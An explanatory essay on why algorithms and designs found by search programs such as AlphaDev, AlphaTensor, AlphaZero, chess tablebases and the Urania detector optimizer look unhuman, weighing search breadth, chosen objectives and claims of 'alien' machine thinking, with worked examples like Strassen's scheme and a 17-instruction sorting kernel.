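# Why machine-found algorithms look unhuman: search, objectives or an alien way of thinking

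## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An algorithm is a series of definite steps for a computation, such as putting numbers in order. People have long written algorithms by hand, and search programs now find some too. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built two well-known ones. AlphaTensor (2022) looks for ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and AlphaDev (2023) looks for short sorting programs. Both have returned results that experts find hard to read, and it is not obvious why.

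*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, a program found by AlphaDev that sorts three numbers in 17 machine instructions, where the best human-written program took 18. A machine instruction is one elementary operation of a processor, and it acts mostly on registers, the handful of storage slots inside the processor. Some instructions copy a value from one register to another, some compare two registers, and some copy a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way. A sorting kernel is a short program that uses such instructions to sort a small, fixed number of values without jumping to another part of the code. Larger sorting routines run these kernels repeatedly, so saving even one instruction is worthwhile.

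The usual kernel for sorting three values a, b and c loads them into registers, makes three compare-and-swap steps and stores the result. Each step begins with a copy, because the swap will overwrite one of the values. AlphaDev's kernel leaves out the copy in the third step. A listing by the programmer Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, helps explain why this does no harm. Step one orders b and c. Step two compares a with the larger of those two, puts the larger value in last place and keeps the smaller one, x. Step three orders x against the smaller of b and c. The usual kernel first copies x into the register for first place, in case x is the smallest of the three. But x can be the smallest only if it is a, which that register has held since the start, so the copy is unnecessary.

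Why did the human version keep the line, and why does its absence look like an error? Perhaps AlphaDev examined far more candidates than any person would. Perhaps its designers set it a goal that people seldom set themselves, since few programmers count single instructions. Or perhaps it reached its result through a way of thinking unlike a person's. DeepMind's own descriptions suggest different explanations. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, write that the system "began looking where most humans don't", which describes where it searched. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, describe that system as "surpassing the realm of human intuition", which sounds more like a description of how it thinks.

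### Output and process

An unfamiliar output is a result that people find strange to read, whatever produced it. An unfamiliar process reaches results through concepts or steps that people do not use. In this report, "alien cognition" refers only to an unfamiliar process, because applying the term to an output would add nothing to calling it odd.

Neither kind of unfamiliarity implies the other. A patient person could find the strange 17-instruction kernel in an afternoon by trial and error, deleting one line at a time from Justine's listing of the 18-instruction kernel, running what remains on all six orderings of three numbers, and keeping any version that still sorts. (AlphaDev instead builds each program from nothing, one instruction at a time, though Justine jokes that it works roughly by deleting lines.) Conversely, a pocket calculator gives 391 for 17 × 23, as a schoolchild would,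 but its circuits work in binary, by steps that hardly anyone uses on paper.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaTensor rediscovered a matrix multiplication method that the mathematician Volker Strassen had published in 1969. A trained neural network helped find it the second time, but a reader couldn't tell that from the formulas alone.

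### Objective, search space and breadth

The objective is the quantity that a search is set to improve. For AlphaDev this was either the number of instructions or the latency, which is the time the program takes to run on given hardware. In branch-free kernels, programs with fewer instructions usually run faster, but Mankowitz and colleagues found that this can fail to hold once a program contains branches. For AlphaTensor the objective was the number of multiplications, though in some runs the reward also included measured running time.

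The search space is the set of all candidates that a search could return. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, calculate its size for kernels that sort three values. They allow four kinds of instruction, each with two operands that can be any of four registers, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible lines. The shortest correct kernels have eleven lines, not counting the six that load and store the values, so there are 64¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, possible programs of that length.

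Search breadth is how many candidates a search examines and how varied they are. The number examined can be tiny compared with the space of possible algorithms. Ullrich and Hack's search examined about 7,000 states for three values, and they put AlphaDev's figure at about 400,000. (Each of their states stands for every partial program that has the same effect, so 7,000 somewhat understates how much the search covered.) A large space does not establish that a search was broad. Press accounts and company posts often compare the number of possible algorithms with the number of atoms in the universe, which describes only the size of the space.

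The number of candidates a search examines is a poor measure of its breadth, because many of them may be similar. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a superoptimizer, a program that searches for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that does a given job. The superoptimizer they used made random changes to a program and tended to keep the ones that helped. In the worst case it went through 31 trillion programs, compared with 12 million for AlphaDev, yet on a two-dimensional map its programs clustered around the starting point while AlphaDev's spread out. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

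People choose the objective and the search space before a search begins. The AlphaTensor team, for example, allowed only whole-number coefficients from −2 to 2 in ordinary arithmetic, and accepted that this might exclude some good algorithms.

### Three kinds of search

Writers often say "brute force" of any program that tries a lot of candidates. At least three different procedures go by that name.

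Exhaustive enumeration examines every candidate, or provably rules out those it skips. Mankowitz and colleagues used it to prove that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three values. The space held roughly 10³² programs, and the search took more than three days even with rules for discarding hopeless ones. Ullrich and Hack discard a partial program once it has erased one of the numbers it had to sort, and they keep only one of any two partial programs that do the same thing to every input. Both shortcuts keep the search exhaustive. Their fastest setting is not exhaustive, because it also discards partial programs that merely look unpromising, and it retains only 222 of the 5,602 shortest kernels.

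A random walk moves from one candidate to a neighbour chosen at random. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) uses one to search for ways to multiply matrices. Its flip graph is a network of correct methods in which neighbours differ by one small algebraic change. The walk can start from the ordinary textbook method, and occasionally a step removes a multiplication. It uses no neural network and no estimate of which direction is promising.

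AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use tree search with a learned guide. The tree is the branching set of moves from a starting position. In AlphaTensor, each move adds one multiplication to the method under construction, and the game ends when the multiplications account for the whole matrix product. In most interesting cases there are more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, too many to try in turn. The learned guide is a neural network that suggests a sample of moves worth trying and estimates how many more moves the position will need. The search follows many continuations, favouring moves that look good or that it has seldom tried, and then picks a move. Finished games are then used to train the network.

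Only this last procedure has a trained part, and a trained part is the most likely place to find concepts that people lack. Calling all three procedures "brute force" hides the difference most relevant to the question of alien cognition.

### What a matrix scheme is

The textbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, computes each of the four entries of the answer C by adding two products. The top-right entry, for instance, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, where the first subscript gives the row and the second the column. The whole calculation therefore takes eight multiplications.

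Strassen's method makes do with seven:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the answer:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

The top-right entry is the easiest to check. The sum m₃ + m₅ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct entry, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The top-left entry works the same way, except that it has twelve terms and ten cancel.

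An explicit recipe of this kind for matrices of a fixed small size is a scheme, and the number of multiplications it uses is its rank. Strassen's scheme, which has rank 7, was discovered by a human and still looks strange. Grochow and Moore (2017), in *Designing Strassen's Algorithm*, remark that it seems to come "out of thin air" and that checking it gives no sense of why it exists. They then explain why by constructing a scheme of rank s(s − 1)(s − 2) + 1 from any set of s vectors with a certain balanced symmetry. The three corners of an equilateral triangle are such a set, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 + 1 = 7. So an output can be unfamiliar for decades and become less so when someone finds a better way to explain it.

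The gain from Strassen's scheme comes from using it on blocks of larger matrices. For 2 × 2 matrices, it saves only one multiplication in eight and needs 18 additions and subtractions where the textbook method needs four. But a 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, and Strassen's formulas remain correct when each letter stands for a block, because they never swap the order of the factors. Seven block products with seven multiplications each make 49, against 64 for the textbook method. Each further doubling of the size multiplies the count by seven instead of eight. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this comes to about 282 million multiplications against 1,074 million.

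*On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm* (Burichenko, 2014) gives the number of additions as 6(7ⁿ − 4ⁿ) for matrices of size 2ⁿ, so for large matrices each doubling in size multiplies the additions by about seven, as it does the multiplications. At size 1,024 the total number of operations is only about 8 per cent below the textbook total, but the gap widens with every doubling. A scheme of rank R for n × n matrices leads to a method for N × N matrices whose number of operations grows as N to the power log R / log n. This power is about 2.81 for Strassen's scheme and 3 for the textbook method. Removing even one multiplication from a small scheme lowers the power, which is why researchers have put so much effort into doing so.

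Some of these schemes work only in mod-2 arithmetic, which uses just 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Any term that appears twice vanishes, and adding is the same as subtracting, so terms can cancel that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic. A scheme with whole-number coefficients also works in mod-2 arithmetic, but a mod-2 scheme may not carry over to ordinary arithmetic. AlphaTensor's best-known result, a scheme for 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, is a mod-2 scheme.

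Kauers and Moosbauer note that nobody can multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with six multiplications, and that Strassen's scheme is essentially the only one with seven. Any search that finds a seven-multiplication scheme must therefore return Strassen's or an equivalent, however it works. When the best answer is unique, we can't infer from its form how it was found. Larger matrices can have many different schemes of the same rank, which leaves more room for the search process to affect the result.

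### What each explanation predicts

If the breadth of the search explains why the algorithms look unhuman, other methods that cover the same space should find similar ones, including methods with no trained part. A random walk that returned schemes as odd as AlphaTensor's would be evidence for this explanation. AlphaTensor might still have found its schemes through concepts that people lack, since different methods can produce similar results, but the oddness of the schemes would no longer be a reason to believe it.

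If the objective is what makes these algorithms look unhuman, changing it should change how the output looks, even when the system stays the same. AlphaTensor allows a fairly clean test of this, because Fawzi and colleagues could add measured running time to the reward without changing the rest of the game. People who adopt the machine's objective, and count individual instructions or multiplications, should also write similar algorithms. Strassen's scheme is an early hint that they do.

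If the process explanation is right, differences between what people and machines produce should remain even when both work in the same space towards the same objective, and inspecting the trained networks should reveal concepts that people do not have. A remaining difference is weak evidence on its own, because two searches with the same space and objective can still differ in breadth. Inspection is more direct, but a concept that nobody has is hard to recognise, and failing to find one may only mean that the tools are poor.

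The three explanations can also all be true at once. In the case of the missing copy instruction, people chose an objective that few programmers work to, the search took place in machine code, which few programmers write by hand, and a learned guide steered AlphaDev towards some candidates and away from far more others. Each could have contributed to the result, and their shares may differ between a matrix scheme and a sorting kernel.

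## How experts react to machine-found solutions

Talk of an alien mind often starts when an expert finds a result strange. An engineer who had reviewed AlphaDev's code for sorting and hashing (turning a piece of data into a short number so that a program can find the data again quickly) wrote in an online discussion that the system had found no completely new approach. In the engineer's view, it had converged on "something incomprehensible for humans" that performed fairly well, which proved that "optimal programs are very inhuman".

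According to this remark, the algorithm looks strange because it is optimal. If that is right, any program optimized far enough for speed will look inhuman, and AlphaDev's way of working has little to do with it.

Other readers of the same code were less surprised. One programmer with experience of sorting libraries saw the three-value kernel as a plain insertion sort (the way many people arrange a hand of cards) with its steps written out and one copy instruction saved. No shorter kernel exists, so at least one specialist found an optimal program familiar. Another participant recalled that an early superoptimizer, by Henry Massalin, had also produced surprising programs. AlphaDev's developers, however, stress the surprise. Mankowitz and Michi write that the missing step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut", and they compare it to move 37, which stunned onlookers when DeepMind's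 Go program AlphaGo played it.

In context, DeepMind's phrase about AlphaTensor "surpassing the realm of human intuition" sounds more like a claim about results than about thinking. Fawzi and colleagues use it in a sentence describing how the system moves from historical schemes to better ones. Their example is multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix. The textbook method takes 100 multiplications, people had reduced this to 80, and AlphaTensor's scheme takes 76.

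None of the matrix multiplication specialists quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* called AlphaTensor's schemes alien. Josh Alman of Columbia University described the work as a proof of concept. Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT thought it "a little overhyped" and called it another tool. Manuel Kauers said that a qualitatively new algorithmic idea from machine learning would be a game changer, which suggests that he had not seen one. The article's writer goes further, arguing that AlphaTensor can't explain its choices because human intuition does not constrain it. That is doubtful, since an ordinary sorting program can't explain its choices either, even though it follows a human idea from start to finish.

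### "Alien" chess

A well-known source of the word "alien" is a conference talk that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, gave in December 2017 about AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* reports that he said it plays neither like a human nor like a program but "in a third, almost alien, way". His examples were AlphaZero sacrificing a bishop and a queen for a better position, and moving a queen into the corner of the board.

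Hassabis was describing how AlphaZero plays, but the article's writer concludes that artificial intelligence itself "can be quite different from the human kind". Dockrill (2017) credits the program with a "formidable, almost alien mindset". Hassabis's more modest guess at the cause was that AlphaZero, having taught itself, had perhaps never adopted the usual practice of giving each piece a value and trying to minimise losses. He also thought that people could use its ideas in their own play, which would be hard if those ideas lay beyond human thought.

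Only part of AlphaZero's play looked strange. In the DeepMind post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that chess players saw an "unconventional" style unlike that of any earlier program. They add that the system also found common human themes for itself, including known openings, king safety and pawn structure.

The computer scientist Ken Regan made a rough measurement of how often AlphaZero chose the same moves as a conventional chess program. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) is his post about AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, then a champion among conventional programs. In replies to readers below the post, he described running the ten published games through Komodo, another conventional program. Komodo's first choice matched AlphaZero's move in 294 of 494 cases, or 59.5 per cent, and Stockfish's move in 68.5 per cent. When he used a copy of Stockfish instead of Komodo,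 the figures were 57.2 and 72.1 per cent. So AlphaZero played less like a conventional program than Stockfish did, but such a program would have chosen more than half of its moves. Regan thought ten games too few to support much, and DeepMind had picked them all from AlphaZero's wins. Some of the agreement must also come from moves that any competent player would find, such as obvious recaptures.

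An expert's surprise is good evidence that people with that training did not expect the result. It is much weaker evidence of the cause, because the expert usually sees only the finished program, scheme or game. It would help to know whether experts react the same way when the procedure that produced the result is fully understood and nothing in it resembles a mind.

### Endgame tablebases

A chess endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a given small set of pieces, together with the outcome of perfect play from each one. Programmers build it by working backwards:

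1. The computer lists all the positions and marks those that are already checkmate.
2. It marks as won in one move every position from which the side to move can give checkmate.
3. It marks as lost every position in which all the legal moves lead to a win for the opponent.
4. It marks as won every position from which the side to move can reach one of those lost positions, and returns to step 3.

The process stops when a full pass marks nothing new, and any position still unmarked is a draw. Captures and pawn promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so programmers build the tables for those positions first.

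Suppose Black has only a king, on a8, and White has a king on b6 and a rook on h1. If it is White's turn, the rook moves to h8 and gives checkmate, so White wins in one move. If it is Black's turn, the king's only legal move is to b8, and the rook again gives checkmate on h8. The computer therefore marks the second position as lost for Black. A person solving a mate-in-two puzzle reasons in much the same way.

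Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev used the Lomonosov supercomputer at Moscow State University to tabulate perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. *Truth From Zero?* notes that some of these positions take over 500 moves to win. Regan judged that no human player would find many of them, nor would any chess program of the time without the tables.

Exhaustive enumeration explains these moves without any unfamiliar idea. The computer applies a simple rule to every position. It uses no concept of a plan or a safe king, and it does not learn. The moves look strange because the rule builds up such long chains.

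The objective is also part of the reason. Tables of this kind can give the fastest forced win, whereas a person would normally settle for a slower one that is easier to follow. A fast win may contain moves with no purpose a player could name except to bring checkmate one move closer against the best defence.

Other chess programs miss the moves too. A simpler explanation than an alien mind is that these programs, like people, examine only a small part of the possible continuations, while the table covers all of them. Treating a baffling move as the mark of an alien mind would imply that the table thinks in a way alien to Stockfish as well as to us.

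### Gravitational-wave detectors

Chess tables are an extreme case because they are exhaustive. A search for new scientific instruments is a better comparison because, like AlphaTensor, it covers only part of an enormous space.

Colliding black holes can cause gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space by tiny amounts. The American observatory LIGO detects these waves with an interferometer, an instrument that compares light from different paths. A half-transparent mirror, called a beam splitter, splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms at right angles. Mirrors return the light, and the two beams meet again. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters how the beams combine.

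Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, looked for better detector layouts. Ten optical elements alone allow more than 100 million arrangements, too many to try one by one, so they built a general template, a grid of cells in which four mirrors surround each beam splitter. The transparency of every mirror is adjustable, as are all distances and laser powers. Making a mirror fully transparent in effect removes it, so adjusting these settings can gradually change one layout into another. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 settings and a 5 × 5 grid has 463.

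A search program, Urania, adjusts the dials. It begins with thousands of designs, many of them random. A physics simulator calculates each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies in the range of interest, and the score includes penalties for impractical amounts of light. Urania then uses BFGS, a standard numerical method, to find small changes to the dials that would improve the score, makes them and repeats. It runs about 1,000 of these searches at once, starts more often from the better designs, and adds a little random noise so that a design can get past a point where no small change helps.

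After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Krenn and colleagues had 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a next-generation detector designed by people. They had first used similar methods to tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range, so a new design could beat it only with a better layout. The greatest improvement in sensitivity over the tuned Voyager was between 2.2 and 5.3 times, depending on the frequency range. These results come from simulations, and nobody has built the detectors.

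The physicists first reacted much as Hassabis had to AlphaZero. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari said the outputs were "really not comprehensible by people" and looked like "alien things or AI things". He said they lacked symmetry and beauty, and that he would have called such a design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him.

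Urania has no trained network that could hold alien concepts. It follows the slope of a score, as other gradient methods do. Such methods also train neural networks, which then go on to make choices, but Urania's output is a set of mirrors, lasers and distances. Its only record of what has worked is its pool of designs. Descriptions of Urania vary. The 2023 abstract of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* refers to artificial intelligence, while another version of the abstract refers to "an intelligent computational strategy". Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* calls Urania "a gradient-based algorithm".

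Even the progress of a search can look like thinking. Krenn and colleagues expected steady improvement from Urania, a numerical optimizer, but found long stretches with almost none, broken by sudden jumps. They describe the jumps as moments when Urania identifies a better strategy and exploits it. If a human designer's progress followed the same curve, an observer might well call the jumps insight.

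### What the physicists later understood

The lack of symmetry and beauty that Adhikari complained about may come from the score, which rewarded sensitivity and penalised excessive light but gave no credit for symmetry or for using few parts. A useless mirror that did no harm didn't lower the score, so the optimizer could leave it in. Urania therefore has a separate routine that removes elements at random and keeps the simpler design if sensitivity does not suffer. Some of the original mess was probably useless parts that a human designer would never have put in.

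Some features still looked strange after the clean-up. In the design that Adhikari discussed with Quanta Magazine, light circulates through an extra three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector. The team took months to understand why this helped. They concluded that the design probably reduced quantum noise using a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Urania was not given the Russian work, and no part of the program represented the principle. But its simulator included the physics of quantum noise, so the search could still find a design that used it.

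Krenn and colleagues use optics that students already know to explain another oddity in the vast majority of the designs they examined. LIGO feeds both arms from one laser through a central beam splitter. These designs have a laser for each arm, and the light from both arms meets at a beam splitter with two outputs in the corner of the L. When the lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light reaches the two outputs with opposite signs, while the signal from a gravitational wave reaches both with the same sign. A mirror across one output then makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up at the other. The arrangement responds to a wave just as LIGO does, but it can use weaker lasers. The design for the widest frequency range has two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager has one 152-watt laser.

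According to Nanowerk (2025), many of the techniques that Urania found are "still completely alien" to the researchers. They may come to understand these techniques with more work, but some designs may never have a short explanation.

People may have missed these layouts because they had explored too few different ideas. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum optics specialist at the University of Toronto, told Quanta Magazine that thousands of people had thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years. Many people can spend that long on a few ideas, however. Caltech Experimental Gravity estimated that researchers had explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years, and that Urania explored thousands in weeks. The estimate is rough and comes from people with an interest in the method, but if it is even close, the difference in search breadth explains much of the surprise.

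Krenn's group has had the same experience with experiments on single particles of light. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two such particles that had never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state. Krenn's student Soren Arlt later used PyTheus, a program that adjusts a general template until it gives the desired state, to look for the best way to do this. The answer looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was "convinced that it must be wrong". It was simpler than Zeilinger's design and used an idea from a neighbouring field, multiphoton interference. A Chinese team built the experiment in 2024, and it worked. Evidently an expert can mistake an output for an error because it is simpler than expected, as with AlphaDev's missing instruction.

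How strange a result looks also depends on how a program presents it. Scientific American compares two of Krenn's earlier programs. He and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to understand MELVIN's output, but could read that of its successor, THESEUS, almost at once. THESEUS was also orders of magnitude faster, so in this case the more powerful search gave the more readable results.

### From strange output to strange mind

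The reasoning that leads from an odd result to an alien mind usually goes unstated. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Trained readers find the result strange.
2. If a process had used only concepts and steps familiar to people, trained readers would not find its result strange.
3. So the process used unfamiliar concepts or steps.
4. A process that uses unfamiliar concepts or steps is a way of thinking unlike ours.
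5. So the program has a way of thinking unlike ours.

Expert testimony supports only the opening claim, that trained readers find the result strange. We can accept that claim for the tablebases and the detectors, but the two readers of AlphaDev's kernel disagreed on whether it was strange.

These cases suggest that familiar steps can produce unfamiliar-looking results. Chess players have always worked backwards from checkmate, and engineers routinely improve designs through small adjustments. LIGO's designers had used computers to tune mirrors and laser power. When a machine repeats such steps millions of times, experts may find the result baffling. Strassen's scheme supports the same point, since it looks unfamiliar even though a person devised it.

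A defender could reply that nobody thinks by checking every position or adjusting 187 dials at once, and that a process on this scale is alien even if each step is familiar. That is a fair use of the word, but the argument then depends on the claim that every unfamiliar process is a way of thinking. A pocket calculator's binary arithmetic would count as alien thought, and so would building a chess table. The philosopher Ned Block raised a related difficulty with an imagined machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Someone may be willing to call all of these thinking, but the strangeness of the output is no reason to do so.

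Klimesch, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, more carefully describes such methods as having "biases distinct from those of human experts". A bias here is a tendency to reach some designs sooner than others. It may come from concepts inside a trained network, or equally from the choice of template, starting points or score.

AlphaZero and AlphaTensor may still reach their results in an unfamiliar way, since both have trained networks, which tablebases and Urania lack. The examples of tablebases and Urania show only that strangeness is weak evidence of alien concepts. How weak depends on how often systems without such concepts produce strange results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with alien concepts gives strange results nine times in ten, and a system without them eight times in ten. Someone who began at even odds should then be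 only about 53 per cent confident that a system has alien concepts after seeing it give a strange result. If systems without alien concepts gave strange results just one time in ten, the same observation would justify 90 per cent confidence.

Nobody has measured these rates, and they can't be estimated from recorded expert reactions, because journalists and developers pick out the most striking results. DeepMind released ten hand-picked wins, and the detector team published its 50 best designs. There is more direct evidence for AlphaZero, because researchers have looked for concepts inside its network.

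## AlphaTensor under three objectives

AlphaTensor is based on AlphaZero and also learns by playing a game. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, but AlphaTensor's designers could choose how to score its game. Fawzi and colleagues tried three objectives: the fewest multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, the fewest in mod-2 arithmetic, and the shortest running time on a particular chip. This is close to an experiment on the role of the objective, although other things changed with each new objective.

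### How the game works

The state of the game is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records what remains to be computed. For 2 × 2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer C. A cell starts at 1 if the product of those two entries of A and B is a term in that entry of C, and at 0 otherwise. For example, c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁, so the cell for a₂₁, b₁₁ and c₂₁ starts at 1. Eight cells start at 1, one for each multiplication in the textbook method. The table for 4 × 4 matrices has 4,096 cells, 64 of which start at 1.

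A move is one multiplication, written as three lists of coefficients. The first list combines entries of A, the second combines entries of B, and the third gives the entries of C that the product is added to or subtracted from. Multiplying one coefficient from each list, in every combination, gives a table of the same shape as the state, and the move subtracts this table from the state. The game ends when every cell is zero, because the moves then add up to exactly the matrix product.

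Every completed game is therefore a correct scheme. Tammy Kolda, a mathematical consultant, told Communications of the ACM that AlphaTensor was "a messy way to get to an algorithm that you can't actually verify". That may be a fair description of the network, whose choices are hard to follow, but anyone can verify the schemes by multiplying out the brackets.

Strassen's second product, m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁, shows why the game is hard. His scheme adds it to c₂₁ and subtracts it from c₂₂, so the move changes four cells. It clears the 1 for a₂₁, b₁₁ and c₂₁ but puts non-zero numbers in three empty cells, raising the number of non-zero cells from eight to ten. The textbook move, a₂₁b₁₁ added to c₂₁, clears the same cell and changes no others. A player who judged positions by counting non-zero cells would therefore reject m₂ as an opening move, even though Strassen's method takes seven moves and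 the textbook method takes eight.

AlphaTensor loses one point for each move. If the table is still not empty after 125 moves, the game stops, and AlphaTensor loses further points equal to an upper limit on the number of moves still needed. The best game is therefore the one with the fewest multiplications. The scoring gives no credit for symmetry, few additions, or formulas that a person could remember.

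The neural network that guides the search receives the current table and, usually, the last seven moves. It proposes 32 moves and estimates a range of possible final scores. AlphaZero used the average of the whole range, but AlphaTensor uses the average of roughly the top quarter. Judging a position by its better outcomes does little harm here, because the game has no opponent and no randomness, and a single very good game is worth more to the researchers than many decent ones.

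Before each move, the tree search runs 200 trial continuations, or 800 later in training. The same moves in a different order lead to the same table, so the search merges those branches. It then chooses among the moves that the trials visited most, leaving out any that look worse than the most visited one.

The network learns from its finished games and from five million practice puzzles. Taking a table apart into few moves is hard, but a program can easily make a puzzle with a known answer by picking random moves and adding them up. None of the puzzles comes from human mathematics. Fawzi and colleagues tested how much each component mattered by removing one at a time, using 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. Without the puzzles, AlphaTensor got no lower than 64 multiplications, the textbook number. With the puzzles but without learning from its own games, it reached 60, and with every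 component it reached 49.

### Fewest multiplications in ordinary arithmetic

With this first objective, AlphaTensor mostly matched the best results of people and earlier programs. Fawzi and colleagues list 20 matrix sizes with dimensions from two to five. For 17 of them, AlphaTensor's best scheme used as many multiplications as the best one previously known. For the other three, it needed fewer. Besides the drop from 80 to 76 already described, it reduced the count from 64 to 63 for 4 × 4 times 4 × 5, and from 48 to 47 for 3 × 4 times 4 × 5.

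It rediscovered known results, including a scheme with 23 multiplications for 3 × 3 matrices, which Julian Laderman published in 1976. It probably could not have found a scheme with fewer. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) gives a computer-assisted proof that every scheme in mod-2 arithmetic needs at least 23. The limit also applies to whole-number schemes, the only kind that AlphaTensor could return in ordinary arithmetic. The proof appears in a new single-author preprint, but the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. In ordinary arithmetic with fractions allowed, the minimum is known only to be between 19 and 23.

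Some of AlphaTensor's results turned out to be quite readable. One concerns skew-symmetric matrices, which have zeros on the diagonal and in which each entry below the diagonal is minus its mirror image above. Suppose a 3 × 3 matrix of this kind has p, q and r above the diagonal, and we multiply it by a list of three numbers x, y and z. The answers are py + qz, rz − px and −qx − ry, which takes six products if we compute them directly. Five are enough:

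- s₁ = p(y − x)
- s₂ = q(z − x)
- s₃ = r(z − y)
- s₄ = (p + q)x
- s₅ = (r − p)y

The first answer is s₁ + s₂ + s₄, the second is s₁ + s₃ + s₅, and the third is −s₁ − s₄ − s₅. This saves multiplications by using products such as s₁ in more than one row, which works because p appears in two rows with opposite signs. The method that Fawzi and colleagues drew from AlphaTensor's solutions uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 products for an n × n matrix. At n = 100 that is 5,049, compared with 9,900 for the direct method. The best previously known method needed about n² products for large n.

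AlphaTensor solved only the cases from n = 3 to n = 6, and people supplied the general rule. It found many solutions with the same number of products, and the researchers noticed that in many of them every product had a single entry on at least one side, as all five do above. They guessed that this form would work for every n and proved it. The result is readable partly because the researchers chose solutions with this structure and set aside others without it.

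The second example looked strange until someone changed the order of its columns. Circular convolution multiplies every number in one list of n numbers by every number in another, then adds up the products whose positions have the same sum, wrapping around at the end of the list. Computing this directly takes n² products. The discrete Fourier transform, a standard tool that re-expresses a list in terms of repeating patterns, reduces the count to n. Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor this problem in arithmetic modulo 17, where only the remainder after division by 17 counts.

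For n = 4 the first of its coefficient grids had these columns:

- 1, 16, 1, 16
- 1, 13, 16, 4
- 1, 4, 16, 13
- 1, 1, 1, 1

Each column lists the successive powers of its second number, although the numbers look arbitrary. The third column, for instance, is 1, 4, 16 and 13, where 13 is the remainder left by 4³ = 64. The second numbers are themselves the powers of 4, and arranging the columns so that their second numbers run 1, 4, 16, 13 gives the Fourier transform in its usual form. AlphaTensor also found the optimal scheme for n = 2 and n = 8, although there were about 10²⁹ possible moves for n = 8.

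So the same kind of system, set to minimise multiplications, has returned both a textbook transform and schemes that nobody can explain. One likely reason is that the problems differ in how many good answers they have. Fawzi and colleagues note that the skew-symmetric problem, unlike convolution, has many solutions with the same number of products, even after allowing for trivial rearrangements. When a problem has a single best answer that people already know, as with Strassen's scheme for 2 × 2 matrices, a successful search can only return something familiar.

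### Thousands of schemes with the same score

Multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices is at the other extreme. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, reached 48 using complex numbers. Before AlphaTensor, the only known scheme with 49 was Strassen's applied twice. AlphaTensor found more than 50,000, and Fawzi and colleagues showed that at least 14,235 of them differ from Strassen's and from one another.

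Two schemes count as equivalent if one can be turned into the other by changes that leave matrix multiplication intact, such as switching to new coordinates. The team computed a kind of fingerprint for each scheme that no such change can affect, so schemes with different fingerprints are not equivalent. Schemes that share a fingerprint may still not be equivalent, so the true number of non-equivalent schemes could be higher.

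All these schemes get the same score, but a mathematician would not consider them equally good. Only about 0.2 per cent have cyclic symmetry, meaning that the scheme stays the same when its three sets of coefficients swap roles in rotation. Someone who wanted an elegant scheme would pick from that small group, while a scheme drawn at random from the whole collection would almost certainly lack the symmetry.

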